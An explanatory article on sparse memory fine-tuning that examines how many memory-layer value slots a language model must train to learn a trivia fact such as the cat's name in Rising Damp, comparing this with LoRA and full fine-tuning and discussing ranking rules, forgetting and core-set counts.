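# The smallest set of trainable parameters that lets a language model answer a fact

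## Facts, trainable parameters and memory layers

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, often to teach it something new. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley taught a model that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was named Vienna. They trained it on statements such as "A cat named Vienna appeared in the TV series Rising Damp" and then asked it for the cat's name. The model contains more than two billion numbers, and nearly all of them stayed fixed during this training. The researchers found that changing 25 blocks of 1,024 numbers, 25,600 in total, was enough for the model to answer correctly. The meaning of this figure depends on how those blocks enter the model's computation and on what counts as knowing a fact.

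### Parameters, gradient steps and LoRA

A language model's parameters are numbers, most of them in matrices that multiply the vectors representing the text in each layer. Together, the parameters determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

Training changes them in gradient steps. For each batch of text, the training program computes a loss $L$, which is large when the model gave low probability to the tokens that in fact came next. It then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each trainable parameter $\theta_j$ and moves the parameter a little way downhill:

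$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $m_j$ is 1 for a trainable parameter and 0 for a frozen one. The model still uses frozen parameters to compute every answer, but training doesn't change their values. In full fine-tuning, every $m_j$ is 1.

Training a small subset of a model's parameters can work nearly as well as training all of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites a result for RoBERTa-base in which training only the bias vectors, 0.1 million of 125 million parameters, gave an average score of 85.2 on a set of language tests, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning. But those tests mostly require skills the model had probably half acquired already, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the result may not carry over to learning a new fact like the name of a fictional cat.

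LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and adds new trainable numbers beside it. For an input vector $x$ and a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $c$ columns, the model computes $W_0x + BAx$ instead of $W_0x$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times c$, and the rank $r$ is small. This adds $r(d+c)$ trainable numbers per matrix. With a rank of 8 and 4,096 rows and columns, the example sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

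Even when LoRA trains few parameters, it affects every text the model processes. The product $BA$ acts on every token, so the changes made to $A$ and $B$ to learn the cat's name also apply to texts about tax law. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Meta method on a smaller model and gave this as a plausible reason why LoRA damaged the model's existing abilities more than that method did.

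### What counts as a fact and as a correct answer

In these experiments a fact is, roughly, anything that answers a short question. Many of the questions come from *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), which gathered some 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions average 14 words, and in a sample of 200 about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles and 4% were numerical expressions. *TriviaQA* also supplies documents to read alongside the questions, but studies of what a model has stored leave them out so that the answer has to come from the parameters. *CHORD* (2026) uses the questions without the documents and keeps each answer's list of aliases, since a correct reply may not match the official spelling.

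The usual scores go back to an earlier dataset, *SQuAD* (2016). Exact match gives credit only if the reply equals an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If $p$ is the share of the reply's words that occur in the accepted answer, and $r$ the share of the accepted answer's words that occur in the reply, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

One error Joshi and colleagues found in their baseline was answering "Napoleonic" instead of "Napoleonic Wars". Here $p = 1$ and $r = 1/2$, so F1 is 2/3 and exact match is 0. When a question has several accepted answers, the highest F1 counts. An average F1 over a thousand questions mixes full and partial credit, so it can't be read as the number of facts learned. Gupta and colleagues used a looser test and accepted any reply that contained one of the aliases.

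TriviaQA consists of public trivia, some of which will have appeared in the training data of any model trained on web text. If a model can already answer a question, the number of parameters that must change is zero. The count is therefore informative only for facts that the model got wrong before training.

### From the feed-forward layer to the memory layer

The blocks of 1,024 numbers belong to an unusual component, which is easiest to understand through the ordinary one it replaces. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process the vector of each token separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the feed-forward layer, leaving out bias terms, as

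$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key, and the layer takes its dot product with the input $x$. The function $f$ (for instance, one that sets negative numbers to zero) turns each result into a coefficient. The output is the sum of the rows of $V$, the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. The layer therefore resembles a lookup table in which many entries are active at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same equation. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, each feed-forward layer had 4,096 entries, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. With so many active, changing any one entry is likely to affect a good deal of unrelated text.

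A memory layer also has keys and values, but it has far more entries and uses very few of them for each token. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) introduced the form now in use, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) extended it to tables with tens of millions of entries. Each entry, consisting of a key and a value vector, is called a slot. The layer processes the vector $x$ of one token as follows.

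First a learned projection turns $x$ into a query $q$. The layer compares the query with the keys and keeps the set $I$ of the $k$ slots whose keys have the largest dot products with it:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}(Kq,\,k)$$

A softmax turns those $k$ scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(K_i \cdot q)}{\sum_{j \in I}\exp(K_j \cdot q)} \qquad (i \in I)$$

The layer then adds up the chosen value vectors in proportion to their weights:

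$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i V_i$$

The version of Berges and colleagues ends with a gate:

$$\text{output} = \big(y \odot \mathrm{silu}(x^{\top}W_1)\big)^{\top} W_2, \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are ordinary learned matrices, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate scales each entry of $y$ by a number that depends on the token, so the same retrieved vector can contribute more in one context than in another.

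In practice a layer runs several such lookups, called heads, in parallel and sums their results. Each head has its own query projection and its own keys, but all heads share one table of values. Lample and colleagues saw very little overlap between the slots that two heads picked for the same input.

Product keys avoid comparing a query with a million keys for every token, which would be slow. The layer stores two lists of half-keys, say 1,024 in each, and every pair of half-keys defines one slot, which gives $1{,}024^2$, or about a million. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes this as a grid, with one half-key giving the row and the other the column. The layer splits the query in two, finds the best $k$ half-keys in each list, and searches only the $k^2$ combinations. This still finds the $k$ highest-scoring slots, because a pair's score is the sum of its two halves' scores. If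 a half-key misses the top $k$ of its list, at least $k$ pairs with the same partner score as high or higher.

Product keys also affect which parameters are sensible to train, because changing one half-key would shift the keys of 1,024 slots at once, whereas a value vector belongs to a single slot. Lin and colleagues train only the values and freeze everything else in the model, including the keys and projections.

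Several consequences follow from the formulas. For one token and one head, the slope of the loss with respect to a value vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_i} = s_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

A slot that the model does not read gets no update, and a slot with a small weight gets a small one. The model in the Meta experiment has a single memory layer, the 12th of 22, and nothing below it changes during training. A given text therefore reads the same slots with the same weights before and after training, and only the slots' contents can differ. As Lin and colleagues point out, training can affect the first word of the answer only if the question reads at least one slot that training has changed. In principle, changing one slot could have a large effect, because its value vector has as many entries as $y$ and can push $y$ in any direction. The algebra doesn't show whether this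 can be done without disrupting the model's output on other texts that read the slot.

Some evidence suggests that facts end up in such a table. Berges and colleagues found that a 1.3-billion-parameter model without memory scored an F1 of 32.6 on TriviaQA. Replacing one feed-forward layer with a memory of about a million slots raised this to 39.5. An improved version with three memory layers sharing 64 million slots reached 62.1, close to the 64.0 of Llama 2 7B, a much larger ordinary model. These results concern the table as a whole and don't show where in it any particular fact is stored.

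### Stored, read, trainable, sufficient

The question "How many parameters does a fact take?" has at least four answers for the same model, and they differ by orders of magnitude. The figures below are for Lin and colleagues' model and count only value vectors. Each vector has 1,024 entries, so the number of trainable parameters is the number of slots times 1,024.

| Quantity | Slots | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
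| Stored in the memory table | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| Read for one token (4 heads × 32 slots) | up to 128 | up to 131,072 |
| Allowed to change in one step of the main fact experiment | 500 | 512,000 |
| Fewest that sufficed for the *Rising Damp* fact | 25 | 25,600 |

Lin and colleagues themselves give 32,768 active parameters for the layer, which is 32 × 1,024 and so covers one head out of four.

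The accessed set is all the slots that the model reads while processing a given text or batch, so its size depends on the amount of text. A batch of 64 sequences with 64 tokens each involves up to 524,288 reads, many of them repeat reads of the same slots. The trainable set is a subset of $t$ slots from the accessed set. Lin and colleagues choose it by ranking slots higher if they are read often in the current batch and rarely on background text.

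Slots are selected again for every batch, so even with a small $t$ per step, training can update many slots over a whole run. Gupta and colleagues report that about 1.4 million value parameters in their model receive a gradient in any one step, compared with roughly 9 million for LoRA, but up to 44 million may change over the whole run. The total grows less when training on a single fact, because if the same batch of paraphrases is repeated, the model reads the same slots and the ranking selects the same ones.

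The smallest sufficient $t$ is the lowest tested value at which the trained model answers the question correctly, so it is an upper bound on the number of slots the fact needs. Lin and colleagues' sweep starts at $t = 25$, so a fact that needed only 5 slots would also get a value of 25. A different ranking might also select 25 slots that work better, or 10 that are enough.

Other methods can train fewer than 25,600 numbers. A rank-1 LoRA on one of this model's 2,048 × 8,192 feed-forward matrices would have 10,240 trainable numbers, though it might not learn the cat's name as well. This suggests that the slots are interesting more because the model never reads them when processing most other text than because they hold few numbers.

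### Storing a sentence and storing a fact

Memorisation is the storage of information specific to training examples. If a trained model reliably continues "A cat named" with "Vienna" but cannot answer a question about the pet in *Rising Damp*, it has memorised a sentence, or part of one. Paraphrase generalisation is more demanding, because the model must answer correctly when asked for the fact in wording that did not appear in training.

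These are not opposites. Nothing about sitcoms or cats implies the name Vienna, so a model that answers any version of the question must have stored something specific to this example. Rewording the question tests how many different wordings let the model retrieve it.

Word order matters because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Lin and colleagues print three of their training statements for this fact, and two of them put the name before the title. In those two, the model has to predict "Vienna" before it has seen *Rising Damp*, and it can learn mostly the reverse link from the title, from Vienna to the show. Only the third, "Rising Damp features a notable feline character named Vienna", gives the clues in the same order as the question.

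How much a training statement differs from the question also matters. Joshi and colleagues compared 100 TriviaQA questions with the Wikipedia sentences that answer them, and found that 69% of the pairs differed in syntax and 41% used synonyms for the main terms. Lin and colleagues made their training statements by rephrasing the questions, so those statements probably differ less from the questions.

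Whether a model reads the same slots for a statement and a question depends on what the keys respond to. Geva and colleagues had annotators look at the texts that most strongly activated 160 keys of an ordinary transformer. In layers 1 to 9, the texts for a key mostly shared superficial patterns, often the same last word. In layers 10 to 16, they more often shared a topic. If something similar holds for a memory layer in the middle of a 22-layer model, its slots would respond partly to wording and partly to meaning. This is a guess, since the two models differ in size and design, but it would fit with a question and its paraphrases sharing some slots and differing in many others.

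## The training experiment: a thousand facts and a limited number of trainable slots

If a question and its paraphrases share only some of their slots, training has to change at least a few of the shared ones, and the researchers have to choose them without looking at the question. Lin and colleagues chose them with a score computed only from the training text and a sample of ordinary web text. They varied how many slots training could change and measured how much the model learned and forgot.

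### One fact per batch

The model has 1.3 billion parameters besides its memory table. Lin and colleagues rewrote 1,000 questions from the TriviaQA test set as statements, then paraphrased each statement to get 64 versions, enough to fill one batch. Each gradient step therefore used a single fact, and they trained the model on the facts one after another.

This disrupts a model more than ordinary training, where a batch mixes many subjects. Sixty-four sentences about the same cat all move the parameters in much the same direction, and the batch has no other examples to correct the model if it starts to predict "Vienna" after every mention of a cat.

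The researchers put each paraphrase in its own sequence and padded it to 64 tokens. Packing several paraphrases into one sequence would have wasted less space, but the model could then have predicted the second by copying from the first, and would have read different slots and received different updates. They did not count the slots read at padding positions.

In a 2025 blog post on the *continual learning problem*, first author Jessy Lin explains the reason for paraphrasing. A single sentence doesn't show whether the model should learn the fact or only the word order, and several wordings make the word order less useful for prediction.

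In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill and Kirkby (2026) wrote invented facts one at a time into a Qwen3 model, using LoRA or full fine-tuning and no memory layer. After twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones if each round of training had repeated a fact in two formats, and 46% if each round had used 24 restatements. So any slot count from the Meta experiment applies to a fact trained in dozens of wordings. A fact trained from a single sentence might need more slots, or the model might not answer it correctly with any number of them.

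### Ranking slots with TF-IDF

The score comes from document search, where TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) picks out the words characteristic of a document. A word scores highly if it is frequent in that document and rare in others, so "the" scores close to zero almost everywhere. Lin and colleagues put slots in the place of words and batches in the place of documents:

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_{j} c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_B(i) + 1}$$

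Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads slot $i$ in the current batch, and the sum runs over all slots. The background set $B$ contains 1,000 random batches from DCLM, a large collection of web text that stands in for the pretraining data. $n_B(i)$ is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot $i$ at least once. These background counts don't change during fine-tuning, so it is enough to compute them once and store them with the model.

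Suppose that one slot accounts for 4% of the reads in a batch and appears in only 1 of the 1,000 background batches. With natural logarithms its score is

$$0.04 \times \ln\frac{1001}{2} \approx 0.25$$

A second slot accounts for 20% of the reads but appears in 990 background batches. Its score is

$$0.20 \times \ln\frac{1001}{991} \approx 0.002$$

The model reads the second slot five times as often, and yet the first scores over a hundred times higher. (Both shares are made up for the sake of round numbers. In the actual model no slot can account for more than 1/32 of the reads, about 3%, because each head reads 32 different slots for every token. Dividing both shares by ten changes neither the order nor the ratio.)

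A slot that appears in every background batch scores zero, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. Among rarely used slots, the logarithm falls slowly, from 6.9 for a slot that never appears in the background to 4.5 for one that appears in 10 of 1,000 batches. The ranking therefore steers training away from slots in general use, such as those that help with grammar, but gives little protection to a slot that matters for one obscure old fact. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that fully preserving the answers to a set of held-out questions might require giving more weight to slots that the model reads for even one question.

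### Training only the chosen slots

Once the slots have scores, training may change the $t$ highest-scoring ones in that step. The model still reads all the others. Lin and colleagues get both with one line of code, which replaces each value vector $V_i$ with

$$\tilde V_i = m_i V_i + \mathrm{sg}(V_i) - \mathrm{sg}(m_i V_i)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for the top $t$ slots and 0 for the rest. The function $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) returns its input unchanged, but the training program treats the result as a constant when it computes slopes. The first and third terms cancel, so $\tilde V_i$ equals $V_i$ and the model's output stays the same. When the program computes slopes, however, only the first term counts, and its slope is $m_i$. A slot outside the top $t$ contributes to the prediction as before and gets no update.

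It helps to work out what such an update does to other texts. Take one head and one training token, and let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the lookup result $y$. A plain gradient step changes each trainable value vector by $-\eta s_i g$, where $s_i$ is the weight with which the token read it. Now suppose another text reads some of the same slots, with weights $s'_i$. Its own lookup result moves by

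$$\Delta y' = -\eta\, g \sum_{i \in T} s_i s'_i$$

where $T$ is the trainable set. The sum measures how much the two texts overlap, counting only trainable slots. If the other text is the question about the cat, the overlap should be large. If it is a paragraph of tax law, the overlap should be close to zero. Restricting $T$ to slots that rarely appear in the background removes most of the terms for tax law, and leaves enough of the terms for the question if the choice is a good one.

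*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a similar quantity in ordinary transformers. It treats factual recall as a lookup in which the model's internal representation of a subject is the key. On this account, the damage to a stored fact grows with the learning rate and with the accumulated overlap between its key and the keys of the new facts, and is smaller if the model was already confident of the stored answer. When the subjects of the new facts were random identifier strings, which overlap least with real entities, forgetting stayed between 0 and 4 percentage points even at a scale of a million. This supports the idea behind the ranking, though the experiments didn't use memory layers or TF-IDF.

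### From 25 slots to 1,000

Lin and colleagues tried $t$ = 25, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, each with learning rates of 0.1 and 2. These values of $t$ make between 25,600 and just over a million numbers trainable per step. They plotted each run's score on the TriviaQA facts against its score on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. For all the methods they compared, settings that allowed more learning mostly came with more forgetting, up to a point beyond which learning got worse too. Sparse memory fine-tuning had the best combinations of the two scores.

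For the main experiment they chose $t = 500$, which they found "sufficient for best performance", with learning rates of 2 and 5. They estimate that a batch reads between 1,000 and 100,000 different slots, so 500 is between 0.5% and 50% of the slots read.

In a second experiment, the model had to learn from the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The researchers cut the pages into 1,824 chunks of roughly a paragraph and filled each batch with synthetic rewritings of one chunk, in sequences of up to 512 tokens. They raised $t$ to 10,000, or about 1% of the table, because each batch held more information. LoRA and full fine-tuning could match the sparse method's score on the target questions, but again forgot much more.

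It would be a mistake to read 500 as the number of slots that a fact needs. Every fact in a run had the same budget, and the score is an average over a thousand of them. Suppose 900 facts need 25 slots and the other 100 need 500. The average would then go on rising until $t = 500$. It could rise in just the same way if every fact got a slightly better answer with each increase, since F1 gives partial credit. (The few facts for which Lin and colleagues give individual figures needed 25 or 100.)

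The facts also arrive in a stream. With $t = 500$, a thousand batches could change up to 500,000 slots, about half the table. The real number must be smaller, since trivia questions have much in common and some slots will rank high enough to be chosen repeatedly. When a slot is chosen again, a later fact may overwrite part of an earlier one, so the final score depends on whether the model learned each fact and retained it through the later batches. A larger $t$ might improve retention by spreading each fact over more slots, or reduce it by making facts share more slots. The best budget for a stream of a thousand facts could therefore be higher or lower than the budget that one fact needs on its own.

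Some of the facts weren't new to the model, either. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues list runs of LoRA and full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, and the seven runs with the smallest learning rates all score an F1 of 0.36 on the thousand questions. These runs probably barely changed the model, so 0.36 is probably where the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model started. The researchers say the model with the memory layer started even higher, and it ended above 0.7. Including facts that need no training in the average makes small budgets look better than they are.

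### What the models forgot

To measure forgetting, the researchers used NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search-engine queries with short answers. After training on the thousand trivia facts, F1 on these questions had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. A second test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and pointed the same way. (The text of the paper names HellaSwag as the second test for this experiment, but the figure has GSM8K.)

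These percentages are relative to a low starting point. By the same reasoning as before, the ordinary model's F1 on NaturalQuestions started at about 0.14, so a fall of 89% would leave it between 0.01 and 0.02. This is a severe loss, since the model can now answer almost none of the questions, but it could answer rather few to begin with. I expect a larger model that answers more questions at the start to give a more informative comparison.

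A fall in F1 also doesn't show that the old facts are gone.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) analyses a minimal mathematical model of fine-tuning on new facts. It splits the displacement of the old facts into a shift common to all of them and a part specific to each. A common shift could spoil every old answer while leaving the differences between the facts intact, and a little further training might then restore the answers. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the lost answers could be recovered this way.

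The comparison involves two different models, because LoRA and full fine-tuning started from the ordinary model, while sparse fine-tuning started from the one with a memory layer. In a further run, the researchers fully fine-tuned the model with the memory layer. Its loss on GSM8K ended at 3.87, whereas sparse fine-tuning kept it below 1.5. So a memory layer does not protect a model if training can change everything else.

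The methods also used different optimizers, the rules that turn slopes into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent (SGD) is the update rule given earlier. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also adjusts each parameter's step according to the size of its recent slopes, keeps a running average of past slopes (momentum), and shrinks all parameters slightly at every step (weight decay).

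Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for every method, and sparse memory fine-tuning already caused less forgetting than the others. Switching it to SGD reduced forgetting further. They say only that AdamW's features can interact with sparsity "in unexpected ways". Momentum and weight decay may be responsible, because the mask blocks new gradients but stops neither of them. In a standard implementation, momentum keeps moving a slot for many steps after it has dropped out of the top $t$, and weight decay shrinks slots that were never in it.

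The other two methods, full fine-tuning and LoRA, still did worse when trained with SGD. The best full fine-tuning run with SGD reached an F1 of 0.65 on the trivia facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01. The best LoRA run reached 0.58, and its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.09. With AdamW, both methods scored above 0.7 on the trivia facts but forgot much more. The optimizer alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

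### What the ranking contributes

Lin and colleagues also kept the memory layer but varied which slots they trained. Training every slot that a batch read scored about the same on the trivia facts as training only the top $t$, but caused more forgetting. The model can therefore learn a batch's fact without training most of the slots the batch reads.

They then ranked slots by raw counts, leaving out the background term. With a budget of 500 or more, the model learned about as much as with TF-IDF but forgot more. At $t = 50$, it also learned less, and the gap in forgetting widened. This makes sense because, as the budget grows, both rankings include nearly every slot that matters for the fact, so the order stops being important. With a budget of only 50, many of the slots chosen by raw counts are ones the model reads for almost any English sentence.

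The choice of background text affected forgetting more than learning. NaturalQuestions gave results similar to web text, while the thousand TriviaQA questions themselves led to slightly less learning and considerably more forgetting. The TriviaQA background lowers the scores of slots that many trivia questions use, but a slot that is essential for ordinary prose and rare in trivia can still score high and get overwritten.

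No run by Lin and colleagues or in the two groups of experiments described below trains $t$ slots chosen at random from those the batch reads. Ranking by raw counts is a weaker control because it still favours slots that many of the paraphrases share, which the question is also most likely to read. The overlap formula suggests that random slots would do worse at $t = 25$, because many of them would belong to a single paraphrase. At $t = 500$ the difference might be small. Without such a run, it is hard to tell whether small budgets work because TF-IDF finds special slots or because almost any slots shared by the paraphrases would do.

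### Two versions on Qwen

The Meta model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, which makes the method expensive to copy. Researchers at the University of Michigan instead inserted memory layers into an already trained model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters. They describe two versions of this approach but don't search for the smallest sufficient number of slots in either.

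In the first, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers at positions 8, 12 and 16 with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general chat data until the model could produce coherent text again before starting the sparse training. They report that the sparsely trained model learned the target task within a few hundred steps, while full fine-tuning learned less and did worse on GSM8K. This is fairly weak evidence because the results appear only as curves, the paper doesn't state the budget, and it names TriviaQA as the training task in one place and HellaSwag in another.

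The paper's main addition is a second ranking rule, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let $p(i)$ be slot $i$'s share of the reads in the current batch and $b(i)$ its share in the background. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is the slot's contribution to the divergence:

$$\mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{KL}}(i) = p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{b(i)}$$

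Goyal and colleagues estimated $b(i)$ from the number of background batches that used the slot, as in TF-IDF. In the second version, Gupta and colleagues counted individual reads instead, so that $p$ and $b$ are the same kind of quantity.

The two rules can score the same slot very differently. A slot that appears in every background batch has a TF-IDF score of zero. But if that slot makes up 0.01% of all background reads and 2% of the reads in the current batch, its KL score is $0.02 \times \ln 200$, or about 0.11, which could put it near the top of the ranking.

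Gupta and colleagues trained on MedMCQA, a set of four-choice medical exam questions, making three passes over 60,000 examples. They put memory layers at positions 6, 12 and 18, each with 16,384 slots, and let each training step change 512 slots per layer. They compared two versions, one in which the memory layers replaced the original feed-forward layers and one that kept those layers and added the memory's output, multiplied by a small scaling factor. In some runs they also trained this factor.

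In their results, forgetting appears as both a fall in TriviaQA accuracy and a rise in perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Model | MedMCQA accuracy | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces layers, KL | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
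| Memory replaces layers, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.50 | 20.7% |
| Memory added, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Memory added, trainable scaling, KL | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |
| Memory added, trainable scaling, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.46 | 24.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

Replacing the layers failed. The model gained about one point on the medical questions, its perplexity rose by about 26%, and it lost 5 to 8 points on TriviaQA. Gupta and colleagues write that this agrees with what Lin and colleagues concluded about overwriting pretrained layers, but the Meta paper contains no such experiment. A simpler explanation is that the discarded layers held much of what Qwen had learned in pretraining, and that the recovery stage, which used 50,000 chat responses, could not restore it. In that case, most of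 the damage happened before the sparse training began.

Adding the memory worked better. With the KL rule, the model gained 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning, and both measures of forgetting worsened slightly at most. Perplexity fell below the original Qwen's, possibly because of the extra chat data. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of the chat-data stage from the effect of sparse updates.

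The row for added memory with TF-IDF, the original ranking rule, is less encouraging. The model forgot almost nothing, but it gained only 0.2 points, and little forgetting is expected when a model has hardly learned anything. Making the scaling factors trainable raised the gain to 2.5 points, though results for this variant differed by about a point between random seeds. There are three of these factors, one per memory layer, and each multiplies the memory's output for every text. Adding these three trainable numbers coincided with a larger improvement than training about 1.4 million value parameters per step had produced without them.

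Gupta and colleagues found that KL tended to keep perplexity lower, while TF-IDF tended to preserve more trivia. They suggest that KL keeps selecting the slots a batch reads most heavily, and that some of these also hold factual knowledge. The made-up slot above shows how this could happen, since TF-IDF would never have selected it.

We can't infer much from any of this about how few slots a fact needs. The budget of 512 slots is about 3% of each table, compared with about 0.05% in the Meta experiment. The run had roughly 11,000 steps, enough to select every slot some 350 times on average. The researchers also trained with AdamW, so slots outside the selection may have changed too, unless their code prevents it. The target was performance on a medical exam, where a model can improve by getting better at multiple-choice questions without learning any particular fact.

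Model size may matter too. In her post on the *continual learning problem*, Jessy Lin suggests that small models have to store several things in the same parameters, and that a larger model with a larger table might learn with even sparser updates. The Qwen model is smaller, with half a billion parameters, so its results can't show whether she is right.

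## Counts for single facts: slots trained, shared and accessed

Lin and colleagues also looked at facts individually, because an average over a thousand facts can't show how many slots any one of them needs. For each fact, they recorded which slots the model read for the question and for its training paraphrases, and reported the smallest budget $t$ at which the trained model answered correctly.

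### The core set

Let $A(u)$ be the accessed set of a text $u$, that is, every slot that any head reads at any token of $u$. For a question $q$ and its training paraphrases $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the core set is what all the accessed sets have in common:

$$C = A(q) \cap A(p_1) \cap A(p_2) \cap \dots \cap A(p_n)$$

The shared slots can be found without training by running the model on each text, logging the slots it reads, and keeping those that appear in every log. Because the keys are frozen, fine-tuning does not change the logs.

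The paraphrases differ in wording but have roughly the same content, so the slots that survive the intersection should be the ones that respond to the content. Lin and colleagues take the size of this core set as a rough guide to how many slots a fact is spread over, and therefore how many training might have to change. The core set is for analyzing a fact afterwards, since the researchers choose the trainable slots without using the question.

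The definition is crude in some ways. A slot counts as read even if the model reads it at a single token with a weight close to zero, and the model can read the same slot at unrelated words in two texts.

A slot outside the core set can also be useful. If the model reads a slot for the question and for only 5 of 64 paraphrases, training on those five can still change the slot's value vector, and the model will read the changed vector when it processes the question. The question's accessed set must include at least one trained slot. The size of the core set is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of slots to train.

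In the published examples, each question is followed by its answer and an end-of-text marker, so the core set seems to include slots that the model reads at the answer's tokens. Those reads come too late to help produce the answer's first token. "Vienna" appears in both the answer and the printed training statements about the cat, so slots that respond to that word could easily get into the core set without helping the model find the answer.

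### Three facts

Lin and colleagues publish counts for three facts:

| Question | Answer | Core set | Smallest sufficient $t$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long was the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin banned over a drugs test? | 4 years | 477 | 25 | about 5% |
| What was the name of the cat in *Rising Damp*? | Vienna | 169 | 25 | about 15% |
| Who was the first US-born winner of golf's British Open? | Walter Hagen | 193 | 100 | about 52% |

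In individual values rather than slots, training could change 25,600 for the swimmer and the cat and 102,400 for the golfer. The three core sets contain between 173,056 and 488,448 values.

The ratio divides one count by another. Some of the 25 slots may lie outside the swimmer's core set, so training may have changed less than 5% of that set.

Lin and colleagues write that core sets typically contain around 100 to 500 slots, and that for most questions the smallest sufficient $t$ is much smaller than the core set. The swimmer and the cat fit this description well, but the golfer fits it less well. For these three facts, the size of the core set is a poor guide to how many slots to train. The swimmer has by far the largest core set but needed no more slots than the cat. The golfer's core set is only slightly larger than the cat's, but given the values of $t$ that the researchers tried, it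 needed at least twice as many slots as either of the others.

The size of a core set may instead reflect how many words the fact's question and answer share with its training statements, three of which are printed for each fact. For the swimmer, eleven words appear in the question (with its answer) and in all three statements: the three parts of her name, "drugs", "test", "attempting", the figure 4, "was", "for", "to" and "a". For the golfer there are four, "Walter", "Hagen", "British" and "Open", and for the cat there are three, "Vienna", "Rising" and "Damp". The core sets follow the same order, with 477, 193 and 169 slots, or between 43 and 56 slots per shared word.

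This pattern rests on three data points, and the batches held dozens of paraphrases that aren't printed. But it makes sense, because a paraphrase can replace almost any word except a name. A fact about someone with a long name will therefore tend to have a large core set, even though the fact isn't any harder to learn.

It also makes it hard to tell whether the core set reflects meaning or just repeated words. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a memory that stores facts about individual users and matches queries by their exact wording. If a fact is written only once, a reworded query retrieves it only if the query ends in the same tokens. The fact therefore has to be written again for each wording someone might use. When this was done, the memory beat retrieval systems by 22 percentage points on paraphrased queries.

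The keys in the Meta model can respond to more features, because eleven layers have already processed the vector they receive. Lample and colleagues tried a memory layer at each position in a six-layer model, and perplexity was worst with it in the first layer (21.5) and best with it in the fifth (19.8). They suspect that the memory needs more abstract features than the input provides. Some of the cat's core slots could therefore respond both to "cat" and to "feline character", which one of the statements uses instead. One could test this by adding paraphrases that describe the show without giving its title and counting how many core slots remain.

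### How many slots the model reads

Lin and colleagues estimate that the model reads 1,000 to 100,000 slots in a batch, so the core set is small by comparison. The trainable set is 0.025% to 2.5% of the accessed set for the two facts that needed 25 slots, and 0.1% to 10% for the fact about the golfer.

The calculation behind their estimate contains an error. They say the model reads 1,024 slots per token, calculated as 32 slots times 4 heads, but that product is 128. Jessy Lin's post on the *continual learning problem* gives 32 slots per token position, which is right for one head. The figure of 1,024 may have come from the length of a value vector.

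The slip has little effect on the range. Sixty-four statements of about 15 tokens each make 960 tokens, so at 128 slots per token the model performs at most 122,880 reads. Many of these reads go to the same slots, so the number of different slots would be well below that, inside the published range. At 1,024 slots per token, the same batch could involve 983,040 reads, nearly as many as there are slots in the table, and an upper limit of 100,000 would look rather low.

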